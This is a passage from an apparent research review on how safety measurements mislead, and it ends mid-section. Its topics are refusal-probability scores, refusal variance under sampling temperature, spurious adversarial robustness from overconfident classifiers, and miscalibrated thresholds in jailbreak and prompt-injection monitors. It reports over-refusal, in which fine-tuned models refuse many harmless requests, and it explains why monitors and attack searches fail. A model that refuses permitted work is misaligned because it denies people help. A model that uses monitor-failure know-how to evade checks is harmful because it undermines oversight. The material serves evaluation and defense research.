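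Nearly two thirds of the increase comes from "I", which could also begin a reply such as "I'd suggest". After "I", the typical probability of "can't" was still only about 1%.

The same model read both versions, so the higher score doesn't reflect a general change in the model's confidence. The increase is also expected, because the rewriting procedure searched for wording that would raise this exact score. The detector matches set phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it may have missed some milder refusals. Still, the result shows that a refusal score can change enormously in a range where it has little bearing on the reply.

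Over a wider range, the same score did much better. The researchers made four rewrites of each of 100 instructions, with the refusal sentence progressively more likely, and sorted them into four sets:

| Set | Mean log-probability per token | Typical probability of the sentence | Detected refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.19 | 0.0002 | 6% |
| 2 | −0.89 | 0.002 | 18% |
| 3 | −0.58 | 0.02 | 49% |
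| 4 | −0.26 | 0.16 | 88% |

The score ranks the four sets correctly. Training the model to answer these instructions also made it more harmful on other prompts, and the harm increased from set 1 to set 4, as the score predicted, though the researchers ran this only once per set. But the probability is badly calibrated as an estimate of how often the model refuses. In the last set it is 0.16, while the model refused 88% of the time, presumably often in words the score doesn't count.

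A model can also score high on refusing harmful prompts because it refuses everything. In another test, the researchers trained a model to answer all 1,000 rewritten instructions with the fixed refusal. It then gave that refusal to all 520 harmful test prompts, a perfect score, but also to all 200 harmless ones. A refusal score on harmful prompts therefore means little without the model's refusal score on harmless prompts.

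### Learning to refuse in the right words

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* uses the log-probability of "I can't" as a refusal score and checks it against labelled replies from Llama-3.2-3B. About 88% of the model's refusals fit this score. Its AUROC for telling refused prompts from answered ones was 0.764, so when a refused prompt is paired with an answered one, the answered prompt scores higher almost a quarter of the time.

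That AUROC deserves some caution because other numbers in the paper are hard to reconcile. The paper describes the log-probabilities as very low even for refused prompts, with cut-offs near −28 (a probability of less than one in a trillion), but it also reports an average probability of 0.631 for "I can't" on harmful prompts. The cut-offs apply to a regression's predictions, not to the log-probabilities themselves, but this doesn't obviously explain such a large gap.

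The paper also compares the model before and after fine-tuning on 200 examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests. It scores each version from the probability of "I can't" on 5,000 prompts, and separately asks a language model to judge written replies to 200 prompts:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused, from probability | 63% | 98% |
| Harmful prompts refused, from replies | 74% | 97% |
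| Harmless prompts refused, from probability | 1% | 30% |
| Harmless prompts refused, from replies | 4% | 38% |
| Overall accuracy, from probability | 81% | 84% |
| Overall accuracy, from replies | 85% | 80% |

Fine-tuning improved the model as measured by the probability score but made it worse as measured by its replies, because the model began to refuse more than a third of harmless requests. Both measures show more refusals of harmful and harmless requests, but for harmful ones the increase was 35 points in the probability score and only 23 points in the replies.

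The wording of the training examples probably explains much of this difference. The researchers began the training refusals with "I can't provide this." to match the wording that the score measures. Before training, the model worded some of its refusals differently, and the score missed them. If the model then learned to begin those refusals with "I can't", the score would rise even on requests it had always refused. The comparison is not exact, since the two measures used different numbers of prompts and the judge read only 100 of each kind. Still, a change in phrasing is a simpler explanation here than a change in confidence.

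### When the first token is enough

Before these studies, *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) had shown that the multiple-choice option with the highest first-token probability can differ from the option a model gives in its written reply. The paper tested six chat models. On questions about public opinion, the two options differed in up to 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and in as few as 13.3% for the largest.

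Refusals caused many of the mismatches between first-token choices and written answers. The smallest model refused about half of the opinion questions, but an evaluator who looked only at the first-token probabilities of the options could still assign it a choice. It also refused every question in the "moral scenarios" part of a general knowledge test. Prompt layout also mattered. When the instructions included a sample answer of "C", the largest model's first-token choice was "C" about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. These models are now old and the questions weren't harmful requests, so the percentages are weak evidence about current refusal scores. But an evaluator who compares only a few label tokens can still make the same mistake.

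*GradShield* is the best evidence on the other side. Its score is a margin between two first tokens:

safety score = logit of "I" − logit of "Sure"

Hu and colleagues chose these tokens by watching three models lose their safeguards during harmful fine-tuning. At the start, "I" was the most probable first token on every harmful prompt for two of the models and on about 85% for the third. After 10 to 25 training steps, "Sure" had replaced it almost completely. The score fell as the attack success rate rose. An attack counts as successful if the reply to a harmful prompt contains no refusal phrase. Hu and colleagues show this relationship in graphs but don't report a correlation coefficient.

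Some of this agreement is expected, because both measures depend on how models phrase refusals. However, the score also worked as part of a filter that removes training examples that would lower it. With 100 harmful examples among 1,100, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 98% without the filter and 1% with it. GPT-4.1 rated the harm in the replies from 1 to 5, averaging 4.96 without the filter and 1.04 with it. The filter still worked when every harmful example began with "I can help with this", which was meant to defeat a score that rewards "I".

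The different results are compatible. Hu and colleagues tracked models as they went from refusing nearly every harmful request to refusing almost none, a change so large that even a crude score should detect it. An AUROC of 0.764 measures how well a score sorts individual prompts for one model, which is a harder task. The meaning of "I" also depends on the prompt. On harmful prompts, these models mostly used it to begin a refusal. On the harmless rewritten prompts in *Safety Offset Learning*, its typical probability rose from about 1 in 110,000 to 1 in 4 without a detected refusal.

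GradShield's margin is still sensitive to confidence, like the mean margin in the four-prompt example. Counting the prompts on which "I" is more likely than "Sure" would avoid this, but a count has no gradient. Another option is to recalibrate both models before comparing them.

Researchers can also score more than the first token. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied a technique that makes a model refuse more or less often by changing its internal activations. They measured a logit difference at every point in a whole reply where the altered and unaltered models would choose different tokens. They used these measurements to find which parts of the model produce the effect, and checked separately whether the written replies were refusals.

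### Refusal rates under sampling

If a model samples its replies, one reply per prompt gives an unreliable picture of how often it refuses. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four models 876 harmful prompts and collected 20 replies to each, using four temperatures and five random seeds, the starting numbers for the sampling. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The table shows the share of prompts whose label was not the same every time:

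| Model | Temperature 0, five seeds | Temperature 1, five seeds | All 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

On average, the share rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. The parameters and prompts stayed the same, so this is good evidence that temperature alone can change whether a model refuses a particular request. However, part of the variation is between full refusals and partial answers. Across all 20 replies, labels changed on an average of 24.9% of prompts, but this falls to 11.4% if partial compliance counts as refusal and 17.8% if it counts as compliance.

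The effect on overall safety was less clear. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, although the four-prompt example implies that a model that usually refuses should refuse less often at higher temperatures. Larsen suggests that high temperatures may produce less coherent text, which doesn't help with the harmful request but isn't a deliberate refusal either. A two-way choice between refusing and complying doesn't account for such responses.

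At temperature 0, a model always takes its most probable token, so labels shouldn't vary between seeds. Yet Qwen 2.5 produced the same text with all five seeds on only 17.6% of prompts, probably because of small rounding differences in the hardware's calculations. The judge also gave different labels to identical replies, on 9 of the 154 prompts where all five of Qwen 2.5's replies matched and on 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama. The judge was sampling at its default temperature, which probably made its labels less consistent.

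The number of replies evaluators need depends on the temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply agreed with the majority label of five replies 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Both figures are slightly too high because the single reply was one of the five. With three replies at temperature 1, agreement was 94.8%.

An average refusal rate also doesn't show how easily a persistent user might succeed. Larsen found 454 combinations of model and prompt, about 13% of the total, with at least one compliant reply among the 20. For half of these, a user would need two attempts or fewer on average to get a compliant reply. That figure doesn't apply to refusals in general, because it excludes every combination that drew no compliant reply. If a model answers a prompt only once in 50 attempts, a sample of 20 replies would usually include no compliant one, and an accurate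 refusal probability would be most useful for such prompts.

### When the reply makes no sense

Reading the replies isn't always enough to judge a model's safety, because fine-tuning can leave it unable to write a sensible one. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins et al., 2026) fine-tuned four models on ordinary tasks and then asked them 1,840 safety questions. Llama Guard 3, a guard model, labelled the replies.

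Before fine-tuning, 27.0% of Qwen-3-4B's replies were labelled harmful. After fine-tuning on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the share was 48.7% for the version with the best accuracy on that task. But models trained on ARC had learned to answer with a single letter, and often did so even when asked for dangerous information. In one version of Qwen-3-4B that the researchers examined, most replies were incoherent single characters, and Llama Guard labelled many of them unsafe. A single character contains no dangerous information, so much of the apparent loss of safety may be because the model became less able to write an answer.

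A search for refusal phrases would produce the same error, because "C" contains none and would count as a successful attack. A first-token refusal score would probably fall too, since training that moves probability onto the letters A to D has to take it from other tokens, including those that begin refusals. The researchers didn't measure this effect, but if it occurs, two quite different methods could lead to the same wrong conclusion.

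The error can also make a safety method look better than it is. With SafeLoRA, which adjusts a fine-tuned model to preserve its safety training, the harmful share for Qwen-3-4B on ARC was between 4.5% and 5.8%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that SafeLoRA also reduced incoherence after this kind of training, at least in the Llama models. Part of the 43-point difference may therefore come from the replies being coherent again. The researchers recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model, alongside any safety score. High perplexity can indicate that the replies are incoherent and the judge's labels unreliable.

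*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures refusal, coherence and harm separately. It uses a phrase search to identify refusals, the original model's perplexity to identify incoherent text, and Llama Guard to rate harm. The phrase search and Llama Guard gave conflicting results on 9,653 of 91,090 replies to harmful prompts (10.6%). In 92% of these cases, the reply contained no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe. Such a reply might explain why a plan is dangerous without using any of the listed phrases, or it might be nonsense. A refusal score would count either one as a failure, even if it perfectly predicted that the model wouldn't refuse.

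## Apparent robustness to adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is a text or image that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. For example, a spammer might misspell one word so that a filter lets the message through. To measure accuracy under attack, evaluators run a program that searches for such an alteration to each test input.

This score counts only right and wrong answers, so confidence can affect it only through the search for inputs that cause errors. If the evaluator fixes the altered inputs in advance, changing the temperature makes no difference, as *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) notes for guard models tested on paraphrases at a threshold of 0.5. But many attack programs build their inputs step by step, using the model's probabilities to decide what to alter next. If those probabilities barely change when the input is altered, the program finds fewer inputs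 that cause errors, and the model looks more robust.

### How the search loses its signal

Suppose a filter labels a message as spam with a margin of 6, and an attack program tries three changes to the message. No single change flips the label, so the program should keep the most promising one and continue from there. The table shows the probability of "spam" after each change at three temperatures, with the probabilities stored as 32-bit numbers, a common format.

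| Change | Margin | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.9975 | 1 | 0.50000150 |
| A | 5.5 | 0.9959 | 1 | 0.50000138 |
| B | 5 | 0.9933 | 1 | 0.50000125 |
| C | 3 | 0.9526 | 1 | 0.50000075 |

At temperature 1, C is clearly the best change. At temperature 0.1, all four probabilities round to exactly 1 because the scaled margins are above about 17, so the program can't rank the changes. At a temperature of a million, the differences are only just large enough to remain after rounding. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 0.5 are about 0.00000006 apart, so a change that moves the original margin by less than about 0.24 can leave the computed probability the same.

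Since temperature never changes the label, the filter has the same weaknesses in all three columns, but the program is worse at finding them in the last two.

Programs with access to a model's internals often follow a gradient instead. With two outcomes, and p as the probability of the correct one:

gradient of loss = −(1 − p) × gradient of margin

When p rounds to 1, this gradient is zero, whatever the program might change.

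### Sharpened text classifiers

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) give the clearest evidence that confidence alone can cause this effect. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2020, to label Rotten Tomatoes film reviews as positive or negative, and ran four standard attack programs against it. They then lowered the trained model's temperature, which made its probabilities more extreme, and attacked it again.

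To check whether a gain was genuine, they fitted a temperature on labelled validation data and ran the attack program on the rescaled model. They then tested the unscaled model on the altered reviews the program found. The table shows the results for one attack program, TextFooler. "PGD" is a common form of adversarial training, which trains a model on altered examples, and "DDi" is a more recent form.

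| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Under attack, with calibrated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.1% | 89.0% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Same model, sharpened | 99.98% | 89.0% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary, normalised gradients | 99.96% | 88.6% | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| PGD | 97.6% | 88.2% | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| PGD, normalised gradients | 99.96% | 88.6% | 58.0% | 17.7% |
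| DDi | 99.97% | 87.9% | 56.5% | 18.4% |

Sharpening tripled the accuracy under attack, but the original and sharpened models give the same answer to every possible review, so they are equally robust and the whole gain is spurious. The other three programs also found fewer damaging reviews, raising accuracy by 6 to 45 points. On AG News, a set of news articles on four topics, sharpening raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 84.8%.

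TextFooler and another program, PWWS, begin by ranking the words of a text by their influence on the output. Raina and colleagues also compared these rankings between the ordinary and sharpened models, and found an average correlation of only 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS. If a program ranks words by how much deleting each one lowers the probability, temperature can't change the order for a two-way classifier in exact arithmetic, so rounding probably caused much of the disagreement.

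The last four rows show how developers can produce the same illusion by accident. DDi was designed for image classifiers, and Raina and colleagues adapted it to text. They traced its extreme confidence to one step, gradient normalisation, which rescales the gradient to a fixed size before every training update. Without that step, DDi's mean confidence was 97.0% and its accuracy without attack was about the same as with it. Adding the step to ordinary training or to PGD produced a large apparent gain in robustness, which disappeared under the check.

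Calibration can also reverse a robustness ranking. Raina and colleagues trained versions of DDi that used 3, 5 or 7 steps to construct each altered training example. Under the PWWS attack, their accuracy was 61.1%, 55.5% and 40.1% before calibration, but 23.1%, 31.1% and 31.2% afterwards. The results varied a lot between training runs, but a developer who relied on the scores from before calibration would probably have picked the least robust version.

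Ordinary overconfidence did not have this effect. The first model in the table was 97.1% confident on average and 89.0% accurate, yet calibrating it made no difference to the attack.

### When calibration doesn't calibrate

Raina and colleagues also made an underconfident version of the ordinary model by raising its temperature until its mean confidence was 50.00007%. They tested two corrections, the same calibration as before and a direct search for the temperature at which the attack did the most damage.

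| Attack program | Original model | Underconfident | After calibration | After direct tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.4% | 31.2% | 31.5% | 31.4% |
| TextFooler | 17.8% | 21.0% | 21.9% | 17.8% |
| PWWS | 20.4% | 25.2% | 27.6% | 20.9% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.1% | 32.2% | 31.5% | 22.0% |

Calibration removed almost none of the false gain. The paper reports the same calibrated result and spread for BAE and DeepWordBug, so one entry may be a copying error, but calibration also clearly failed for TextFooler and PWWS. Raina and colleagues suggest that the correct temperature is hard to find because it must lie between 0 and 1, whereas the correct temperature for an overconfident model can be any number above 1.

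There is probably a simpler reason. A mean confidence of 50.00007% corresponds to a margin of about three millionths, so the model gives the correct answer a probability of almost exactly 0.5 at any temperature near 1. The loss that calibration minimises is therefore almost flat, and its gradient does little to guide the fitting. This lack of signal also hampers the attack. The right temperature was roughly one millionth, but the mean confidence after fitting was still 50.00004%. The model had not been calibrated at all, so this result doesn't show that a calibrated search would fail.

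Direct tuning avoids the problem because it doesn't use a gradient. Raina and colleagues ran DeepWordBug on validation reviews at temperatures from a ten-billionth to a million, searching for the one that gave the lowest accuracy. The temperature they found also worked for the other three programs. The drawback is that every candidate temperature requires another attack. Raina and colleagues recommend calibration as a minimum for all robustness tests, but an evaluator who uses it should confirm that the model's confidence has changed.

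More flexible corrections can make the distortion worse. A multi-class form of Platt scaling that can adjust each class separately raised the underconfident model's accuracy under the TextFooler attack to 70.3%.

### Earlier cases in image classifiers

Researchers first saw this problem in defensive distillation, a defence for image classifiers. The developer trains a network at a high temperature, such as 100, on the probabilities output by an earlier network, then runs it at temperature 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that this training raised the average size of the logits from 5.8 to 482. An existing attack on images of handwritten digits succeeded against the distilled network only 0.45% of the time.

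Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by 100 during the search and made two other small changes to the attack. It then succeeded 96.4% of the time against a distilled network and 86% of the time against an ordinary one, so the defence seems to have added no security. Because they changed three things at once, the experiment doesn't isolate confidence as cleanly as the sharpened DeBERTa does. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains that several other attacks on distilled networks failed because the gradients were so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounded them to zero.

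*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) described a wider class of such failures. A defence has obfuscated gradients if it deprives an attack of useful gradients without removing the inputs that fool the model. Extreme confidence can do this, as can random noise and steps that have no gradient. Of nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine learning conference, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The paper concluded that standard adversarial training did not have this problem.

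They also listed five warning signs:

- A one-step attack works better than one that takes many steps.
- An attack without access to the model's internals works better than one with access.
- An attack fails on some inputs even when it may change them without limit.
- Random sampling finds damaging inputs that a gradient search misses.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack more successful.

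*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that these five signs miss some cases, so their absence does not prove that a gain is genuine.

Another approach is to design a search that doesn't depend on temperature. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that dividing one image classifier's logits by a constant lowered its measured robustness without changing any of its decisions. They proposed that attacks should instead try to raise this score:

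DLR = −(correct logit − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

Like the relative margin drop, this ratio is the same at every temperature. Croce and Hein combined attacks using this ratio with two other kinds of attack and retested more than 50 models. All but one were less robust than the original papers had reported, though better search methods also contributed to the difference. The formula needs at least three possible outcomes, so it doesn't work for a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative, or for a guard model that answers only "safe" or "unsafe".

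Rescaling logits by a fixed factor can create a false gain in robustness as well as remove one. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied the logits of three image classifiers by 10 while searching for adversarial inputs. Accuracy under attack fell from 53.8% to 43.9% for the newer, geometry-aware method. It rose from 46.7% to 52.6% and from 46.8% to 68.6% for two older methods, because the larger logits weakened the attack on them. A fair comparison uses the most damaging scale for each model, which moves the geometry-aware method from first place to last.

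### A gain that survives the check

Raina and colleagues also tried to use temperature to make a model genuinely more robust. They trained DeBERTa at a temperature of 200, using normalised gradients, and ran it at temperature 1. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 56.6%, but fell to 26.8% with a calibrated search. A model trained in the same way at temperature 1 scored 18.8% with the calibrated search, so training at the higher temperature improved accuracy by about 8 points. The gains under the other three programs were between 3 and 14 points. Accuracy without an attack fell by 1 point.

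This gain is less certain than the false one. The TextFooler result had a standard deviation of 4.6 points across training runs, and 200 was the best of the six temperatures reported for this dataset. On AG News, raising the training temperature from 1 to 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%. When the researchers used only about a tenth of the AG News training data, the same change raised accuracy from 32.3% to 38.3%, a reversal they cannot explain.

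Raina and colleagues tentatively suggest that robustness improved on film reviews because training at a high temperature pushes the logits further apart, so an attacker has to move them further to change the answer. This can't be the full explanation, because multiplying all the logits by 10 also pushes them apart, but it makes every word change move them 10 times as far, so the attack is no harder. The gain is real only if the gaps between the logits grew by a larger factor than the effect of the attacker's changes, and Raina and colleagues did not measure this.

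### When the attacker can't undo the scaling

A failed search may be real protection if actual attackers can't rescale the model either, which depends on what outputs they can see. Anyone with the logits or precise probabilities can apply a temperature. But if a service rounds a probability to exactly 1, rescaling can't restore the lost information.

Such an attacker could look for damaging inputs on a different model and try them on the target. Raina and colleagues tested this by giving the DDi model the altered reviews that TextFooler had found for the ordinary model. DDi still got 52.5% of reviews right, compared with 56.5% when TextFooler searched DDi directly and 18.4% when it searched a calibrated copy. Extreme confidence therefore obstructed these attackers, which is a benefit if the service keeps its logits secret. However, it doesn't protect a model whose weights are public or affect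 searches that use only the labels.

An evaluator should therefore report what access the attack had to the model. A claim that few damaging inputs exist requires a search that uses the logits. Copying inputs from another model is a poor substitute, because it would have missed most of DDi's false gain in this test.

### Generative language models

Raina and colleagues tested only small classifiers and noted that generative models remained a gap. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed a generative model's temperature during an attack search and measured the effect on its apparent robustness. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) comes closest. It used generative models, Llama 3 and Mistral, as classifiers and found that a search guided by the model's stated confidence caused more errors than searches that used only labels. It did not test what happens when that confidence becomes extreme.

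Language models used as content moderators may well be confident enough to have this problem. *Safety-Flag* (2026) fitted temperatures of between 5.7 and 8.1 for four open models in this role. At a temperature of 8.1, a message with a calibrated confidence of 0.92 has a margin of about 20 before correction, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds its probability to 1. An attack search guided by that probability would get no signal from small changes to the message.

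There is less reason to expect the same effect in attacks that try to make a chatbot comply with a harmful request. Some of these attacks search for wording that raises the log-probability of a chosen reply. The reply's probability p starts out low, so the factor (1 − p) in the gradient is close to 1, and the gradient signal remains strong even if the model assigns a very high probability to refusing.

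Published results can't settle the question, because weak searches produce similar patterns. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of attack on chat models. Against Qwen3-4B, a gradient-based attack succeeded on 36% of harmful requests, while an attack that only rewrote the request in response to the model's replies succeeded on 98%. A gradient-based attack doing worse than one that doesn't use gradients is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs. But the gradient-based attack ran for only ten steps and could only add a short string to the request, and either limit might explain its lower success rate. Repeating it at several search temperatures, while keeping the model's replies at the usual temperature, would show whether confidence played any part.

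## Monitor and guard-model scores

A monitor's threshold can fail even when no attacker is probing it for weaknesses, because chatbot users write differently from the people who wrote the texts the developer used to set the threshold. The monitor's detection rate can then look much better than it is, even if the monitor still ranks harmful and harmless texts well.

### Setting a threshold from harmless text

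For a set C of harmless calibration texts and a false-positive budget α, the share of them that may set off an alarm, Tehabsim and colleagues write the threshold τ as:

τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x in C})

Here s(x) is the monitor's score for text x, and Q₁₋α is the value that a fraction 1 − α of the scores do not exceed. With 200 calibration texts and a 5% budget, the developer sorts the scores and puts the threshold just below the ten highest. With a 1% budget, only two texts lie above the threshold, so its value depends heavily on which texts are chosen.

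The rule needs no harmful examples, but it assumes that harmless texts in use will score like the texts in C. Suppose the log-odds of harm follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −4 for calibration texts and −1 for attacks. A threshold of about −2.36 then flags 5% of calibration texts and 91% of attacks. If real users' harmless messages centre on −3 instead, the same threshold flags 26% of them. Refitting the threshold to these messages restores the 5% rate but lowers detection to 64%. The AUROC on real messages is still 0.92, so a developer who checked only the ranking would see little wrong.

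### A 5% budget on real user prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues tested this with monitors that look for jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a chatbot ignore its safety training. Four of the monitors use the internal state of the chatbot they protect:

- **MTK** compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmful, and looks for patterns that are unusual in harmless text.
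- **GradSafe** compares the gradients a prompt produces with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- **HiddenDetect** looks for signs of refusal in the activations.
- **A linear probe** classifies the activations directly, after training on MTK's reference prompts.

A fifth monitor, windowed perplexity, measures only how improbable the wording is. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, all now several generations old, and the attacks came from twelve published families. The researchers set thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and measured false alarms on two collections of real user prompts, ToxicChat and WildChat.

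With a nominal false-positive budget of 5%, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the chatbot. The probe, GradSafe and windowed perplexity also exceeded the budget on all four chatbots, and HiddenDetect did so on three. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 monitor-chatbot pairs exceeded the budget.

The researchers then refitted the thresholds on about 1,000 other ToxicChat prompts. The table shows the effect on the linear probe, with detection averaged over the twelve attack families:

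| Chatbot | False alarms, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | False alarms, refitted | Attacks caught, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 3.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 2.8% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | about 5% | 40.3% |

On Llama-2, about 25 points of the probe's apparent coverage came from a threshold that flagged one harmless prompt in five. For the first three chatbots, keeping to the 5% budget would reduce coverage slightly less than the measured drop, because their refitted thresholds flagged fewer than 5% of harmless prompts.

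Poorly fitted thresholds can also hide differences between monitors. On Mistral, with thresholds fitted on Dolly, GradSafe caught 75.4% of attacks and the probe caught 76.5%, but GradSafe also flagged 30.4% of harmless prompts. With refitted thresholds, GradSafe caught 35.0% of attacks and the probe caught 50.6%.

Chance explains little of this. The researchers calculate that fitting a threshold on only 200 prompts would rarely push the false-positive rate above about 9% by chance, and most of the results exceeded that. MTK thresholds fitted on equally small samples of ToxicChat also produced fewer false alarms than the Dolly thresholds. MTK and the probe may have failed partly because their reference data include other Dolly prompts, which would make Dolly look especially harmless. That can't explain the same failure in GradSafe or windowed perplexity, which don't use Dolly in this way.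 Some of the WildChat alarms may be correct, because an automatic process labelled those prompts as harmless.

The monitors were the same before and after refitting, so this is good evidence that a change in harmless traffic alone can make a threshold unreliable. However, the detection rates measure something narrower than safety, because they count flagged attack prompts whether or not the chatbot would have given a harmful reply.

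### Thresholds on unseen datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), Fomin found that no single threshold for flagging malicious prompts suits every source of text. Fomin trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, each time leaving out one of 17 datasets and testing the probe on it. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some held-out datasets to 0.73 on another. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the false-alarm rate ranged from 0.4% on Dolly to 17.4% on a collection of company emails.

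Part of the reason may be that the probes learn to recognize where a text comes from. A classifier trained on the same activations could identify a prompt's source dataset 89.1% of the time. If most emails in the training data are harmless, a probe can learn to treat looking like an email as evidence of harmlessness, but not when the email dataset is left out of training. However, removing the activation directions that best identified the source made the probes slightly worse overall, so those directions also seem to carry information about attacks.

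The probes' rankings, like their thresholds, were less reliable on unseen datasets. The AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when they didn't. But the 0.912 pools scores from 17 different probes. Even if two probes each ranked their own dataset perfectly, one might give higher scores to everything, so that its harmless texts outscored the other's attacks. Shifted scores could therefore explain some of the drop, but not all of it, because the AUROC within single unseen datasets was as low as 0.655.

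### High AUROC, few detections

Even with a threshold fitted to the right traffic, a monitor can miss nearly all of an attack family on which it has a high AUROC. Suppose every attack in the family gets the same score, and 6% of harmless texts score higher. The AUROC is then 0.94. A threshold set to flag 5% of harmless texts lies above the attacks, so the monitor catches none of them, while a threshold set to flag 7% catches them all.

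MTK came close to this extreme on Llama-2. Its AUROC on the SAA family of attacks was 0.942, but at the refitted threshold it caught only 11.4% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. If the scores for attacks and harmless prompts had followed bell curves of equal width with the same AUROC, MTK would have caught about 72% of the attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. Lowering the threshold until false alarms reached 7.6% caught every attack. Tehabsim and colleagues measured false alarms on 500 harmless prompts, so this increase amounts to 11 more prompts flagged.

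The SAA test prompts all make the same underlying request, but the result doesn't seem to depend on this, because MTK also caught only 11.2% of 850 prompts with different requests. Other families show the same pattern. Of the 16 combinations of internal monitor and chatbot, 11 had at least one sizeable family with an AUROC of at least 0.85 and a detection rate below 20%. Excluding SAA, 9 combinations still had such a family.

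With a 1% budget, AUROC can rank the worse monitor higher. On Llama-2, MTK had a mean AUROC of 0.935, while windowed perplexity had only 0.574, not much better than guessing. Yet perplexity caught more attacks than MTK (17.1% against 12.5%) and set off fewer false alarms. It detects a few kinds of attack with near certainty and is almost useless on the rest. AUROC barely reflects that strength because it averages over all false-alarm rates, including ones no deployer would accept.

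### Ranking failures and operating-point failures

A monitor may detect few attacks because it ranks them badly, or because it ranks them well but its threshold is in the wrong place. Tehabsim and colleagues call these ranking failures and operating-point failures. Telling them apart requires the AUROC and the false-alarm rate on the same traffic.

Some useful cases come from Biswas (2026), who tested detectors of prompt injection in *Confidently Wrong*. Prompt injection hides instructions in a document that an AI system will read. Biswas set each detector's threshold for 1% false alarms on 399 harmless prompts, then left it unchanged for attacks hidden in documents. The table combines two of these results with two from Tehabsim and colleagues:

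| Monitor and attack | AUROC | False alarms | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect on Llama-3, SAA | 0.090 | 4.0% | 0% |
| ProtectAI-v2, hidden instructions | 0.424 | 39.7% | 30.7% |
| MTK on Llama-3, SAA | 0.918 | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge, hidden instructions | 0.909 | 0.1% | 19.5% |

HiddenDetect gives most SAA attacks lower scores than harmless prompts, so no reasonable threshold would help. ProtectAI-v2, a small classifier, also ranks inputs worse than chance, and its threshold had drifted so far that it flagged two in five harmless documents.

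MTK has almost the same AUROC as the judge, a general language model asked whether a text contains an injection, but the two have different problems. MTK already produces most of the false alarms its 5% limit allows, and the attacks score just below a group of high-scoring harmless prompts. A lower threshold would help only a deployer who can accept more false alarms. The judge produces only a tenth of the false alarms its 1% limit allows, so its threshold is too high for documents.

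The evidence does not fully support Biswas's claim that the judge's result is a pure calibration failure. A lower threshold would probably catch more attacks, but Biswas does not report how many the judge would catch at 1% false alarms on documents. MTK's results show that a detector can have an AUROC above 0.9 and still catch almost nothing at a strict budget.

MTK's operating point also depends on its reference prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew these and kept the test prompts fixed, detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. In another experiment, they replaced 200 of the 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the change lowered average detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5% and didn't improve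 detection of SAA. A developer could hide the drop in the other families on Llama-3 by reporting only the SAA result.

### Changing a judge's instructions

A language model used as a judge has no adjustable threshold if it answers only "safe" or "unsafe". Its instructions set the operating point instead. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four versions of the instructions and tested it on about 10,000 prompts, some containing injected instructions:

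| Instructions | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Naming the type of attack | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| With three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| "Security analyst" role | 93.0% | 18.9% |

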